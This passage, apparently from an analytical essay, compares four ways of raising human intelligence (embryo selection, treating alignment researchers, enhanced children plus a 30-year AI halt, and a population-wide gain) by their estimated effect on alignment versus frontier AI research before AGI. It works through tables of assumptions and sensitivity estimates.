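All of this assumes that the halt lasts 30 years, far longer than anything AI companies have proposed. The Decoder reported that Anthropic wants the world to have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI. A comment on the post *We have to Upgrade* suggests that brain implants might help a treaty without making anyone smarter, by letting American and Chinese leaders verify that they are telling each other the truth about it. Nobody has such an implant, and leaders might refuse one.

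Of the four cases, only this one could plausibly decide whether people solve alignment. It also depends on the most things going right, and if it worked, most of the credit would go to a halt that delayed AGI for 30 years.

### Three IQ points for everyone

A gain of 0.2 SD for everyone within ten years requires a method that works on adults, since most people who will be alive in 2036 have already been born. This gain would add 334,000 people above +4 SD, more than doubling the present number. At current rates, about 330 of them would work in AI and 30 in alignment.

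Every researcher in both alignment and frontier AI would also become about 25% more productive. That is like adding 250 alignment researchers and 2,500 frontier researchers. On the shared assumptions, the benefit is 1,000 units and the harm is 2,500, so the net effect is more dangerous AI. An equal speed-up also wouldn't help alignment research overtake frontier AI.

Unlike the other programmes, this one would reach every voter, official and legislator. Hanushek and Woessmann's estimate implies that it would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth once everyone had it, and that the economy would be roughly 6% larger after 20 years. Governments might make somewhat better decisions about AI, but nobody knows how much three points would help. The chance that the full gain arrives before AGI is 82%, 39% or 0.2%.

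The programme could raise or lower the danger from AI, depending mainly on whether better government makes up for faster AI research. In most other ways, it would be very good for the world.

### The results

The timing percentages are for the slow, middle and fast forecasts, in that order. In the alignment output row, the lower figure applies if AI can replace people, and the higher one applies if human judgement is the bottleneck. In the halted case, the human share stays at 60% because AI stops improving.

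| | Embryo selection in 1% of births | Treatment for 500 alignment researchers | 10,000 children and a halt | 0.2 SD for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome at stake | Solving alignment before AGI | Doing more alignment research before AGI | Solving alignment, or extending the halt | Better research, government and growth |
| People added above +4 SD | 2,650 from ten years of births | 29 | 5,000 | 334,000 |
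| Of these, in alignment | 0.2 | 29 | 250 | 30 |
| Chance of being ready before AGI | 67%, 15%, 0% | 94%, 75%, 17% | 98%, 90%, 66% | 82%, 39%, 0.2% |
| Human share of research by then | 10% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Rise in alignment output | 0.02–0.2% | 6–20% | 140–240% | 5–25% |
| Likely direction | Slightly harmful | Safer, unless many frontier researchers use it | Safer, if at least a fifth of those in AI choose alignment | Unclear |
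| Verdict | Too small and probably too late | Modest benefit | Possibly decisive | Good for the world, doubtful for AI safety |
| Main uncertainty | When AGI arrives | Whether the method will exist | Whether the halt lasts and the method works | Whether better government offsets faster AI research |

### Changing one input at a time

The next table multiplies the number of people added above +4 SD by the chance that they are ready before AGI under the middle forecast. It shows how many times larger this product becomes when one input changes.

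| Case | Twice the gain | Ten years earlier | Ten times the adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 6.6 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Treatment for researchers | 3.3 | 1.3 (ready now) | 2 (the whole field) |
| 10,000 children and a halt | 2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Everyone | 3.1 | 2.6 (ready now) | Impossible |

Adoption matters most for embryo selection, but even if 10% of births used it, only two or three of the people added above +4 would work on alignment, so the verdict stays the same. If the threshold were +5, doubling the gain would help as much as increasing adoption tenfold. Delaying AGI by ten years would have the same effect as having started in 2017.

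Wider adoption could erase the benefit of the researchers' treatment. Ten times as many users would be 5,000 people, of whom only 1,000 could be alignment researchers. If the other 4,000 were frontier AI researchers, the good and harm would cancel exactly. Doubling the gain is the best improvement under the middle forecast. Under the fast one, having the treatment now would be better, because three years is probably too long to wait.

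The table is misleading about the 10,000 children because it shows whether they start work in time but not how long they can work. Starting earlier would change this verdict the most. If the children were born ten years earlier, the chance that they could work for ten years before AGI would rise from 40% to 90% on the middle forecast. Having ten times as many children would help less if each step of the research depends on the one before. A gain of 8 SD would put about 8,400 children above +7 SD instead of 14, but there is no evidence that such a gain is possible or safe.

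On the middle forecast, doubling the universal gain is about as valuable as getting it ten years earlier. Neither change removes the doubt about direction, because both fields would still speed up together. On the fast forecast, only getting it earlier matters.

### Common mistakes

One mistake is to count people instead of relevant workers. The universal gain and the treatment for researchers each add about 30 alignment researchers above +4 SD, though the first reaches over eight billion people and the second reaches 500.

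Another mistake is to multiply the average gain by the number of people when only those above a threshold can do the work. Ten years of embryo selection gives 13 million children half an SD each, or 6.6 million SDs in total. The programme for 10,000 children gives 40,000 SDs, so by this measure it is 165 times smaller. But it puts almost 1,600 people above +5 SD, compared with about 41 for embryo selection. The opposite mistake is to assume a threshold for work that depends on total effort.

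The years of training are also easy to overlook. If an embryo selection programme starts in 2027, the children will need 20 years before they can affect AI. On the middle forecast, ignoring this delay makes embryo selection look more than six times as likely to arrive in time as it is.

Finally, people often assume that influence is beneficial. A 25% rise in everyone's research output would have a very large effect on AI, but only about a tenth of the added work in these two fields would go to alignment. Whether the rise would be good depends on how much harm the rest of that work does.
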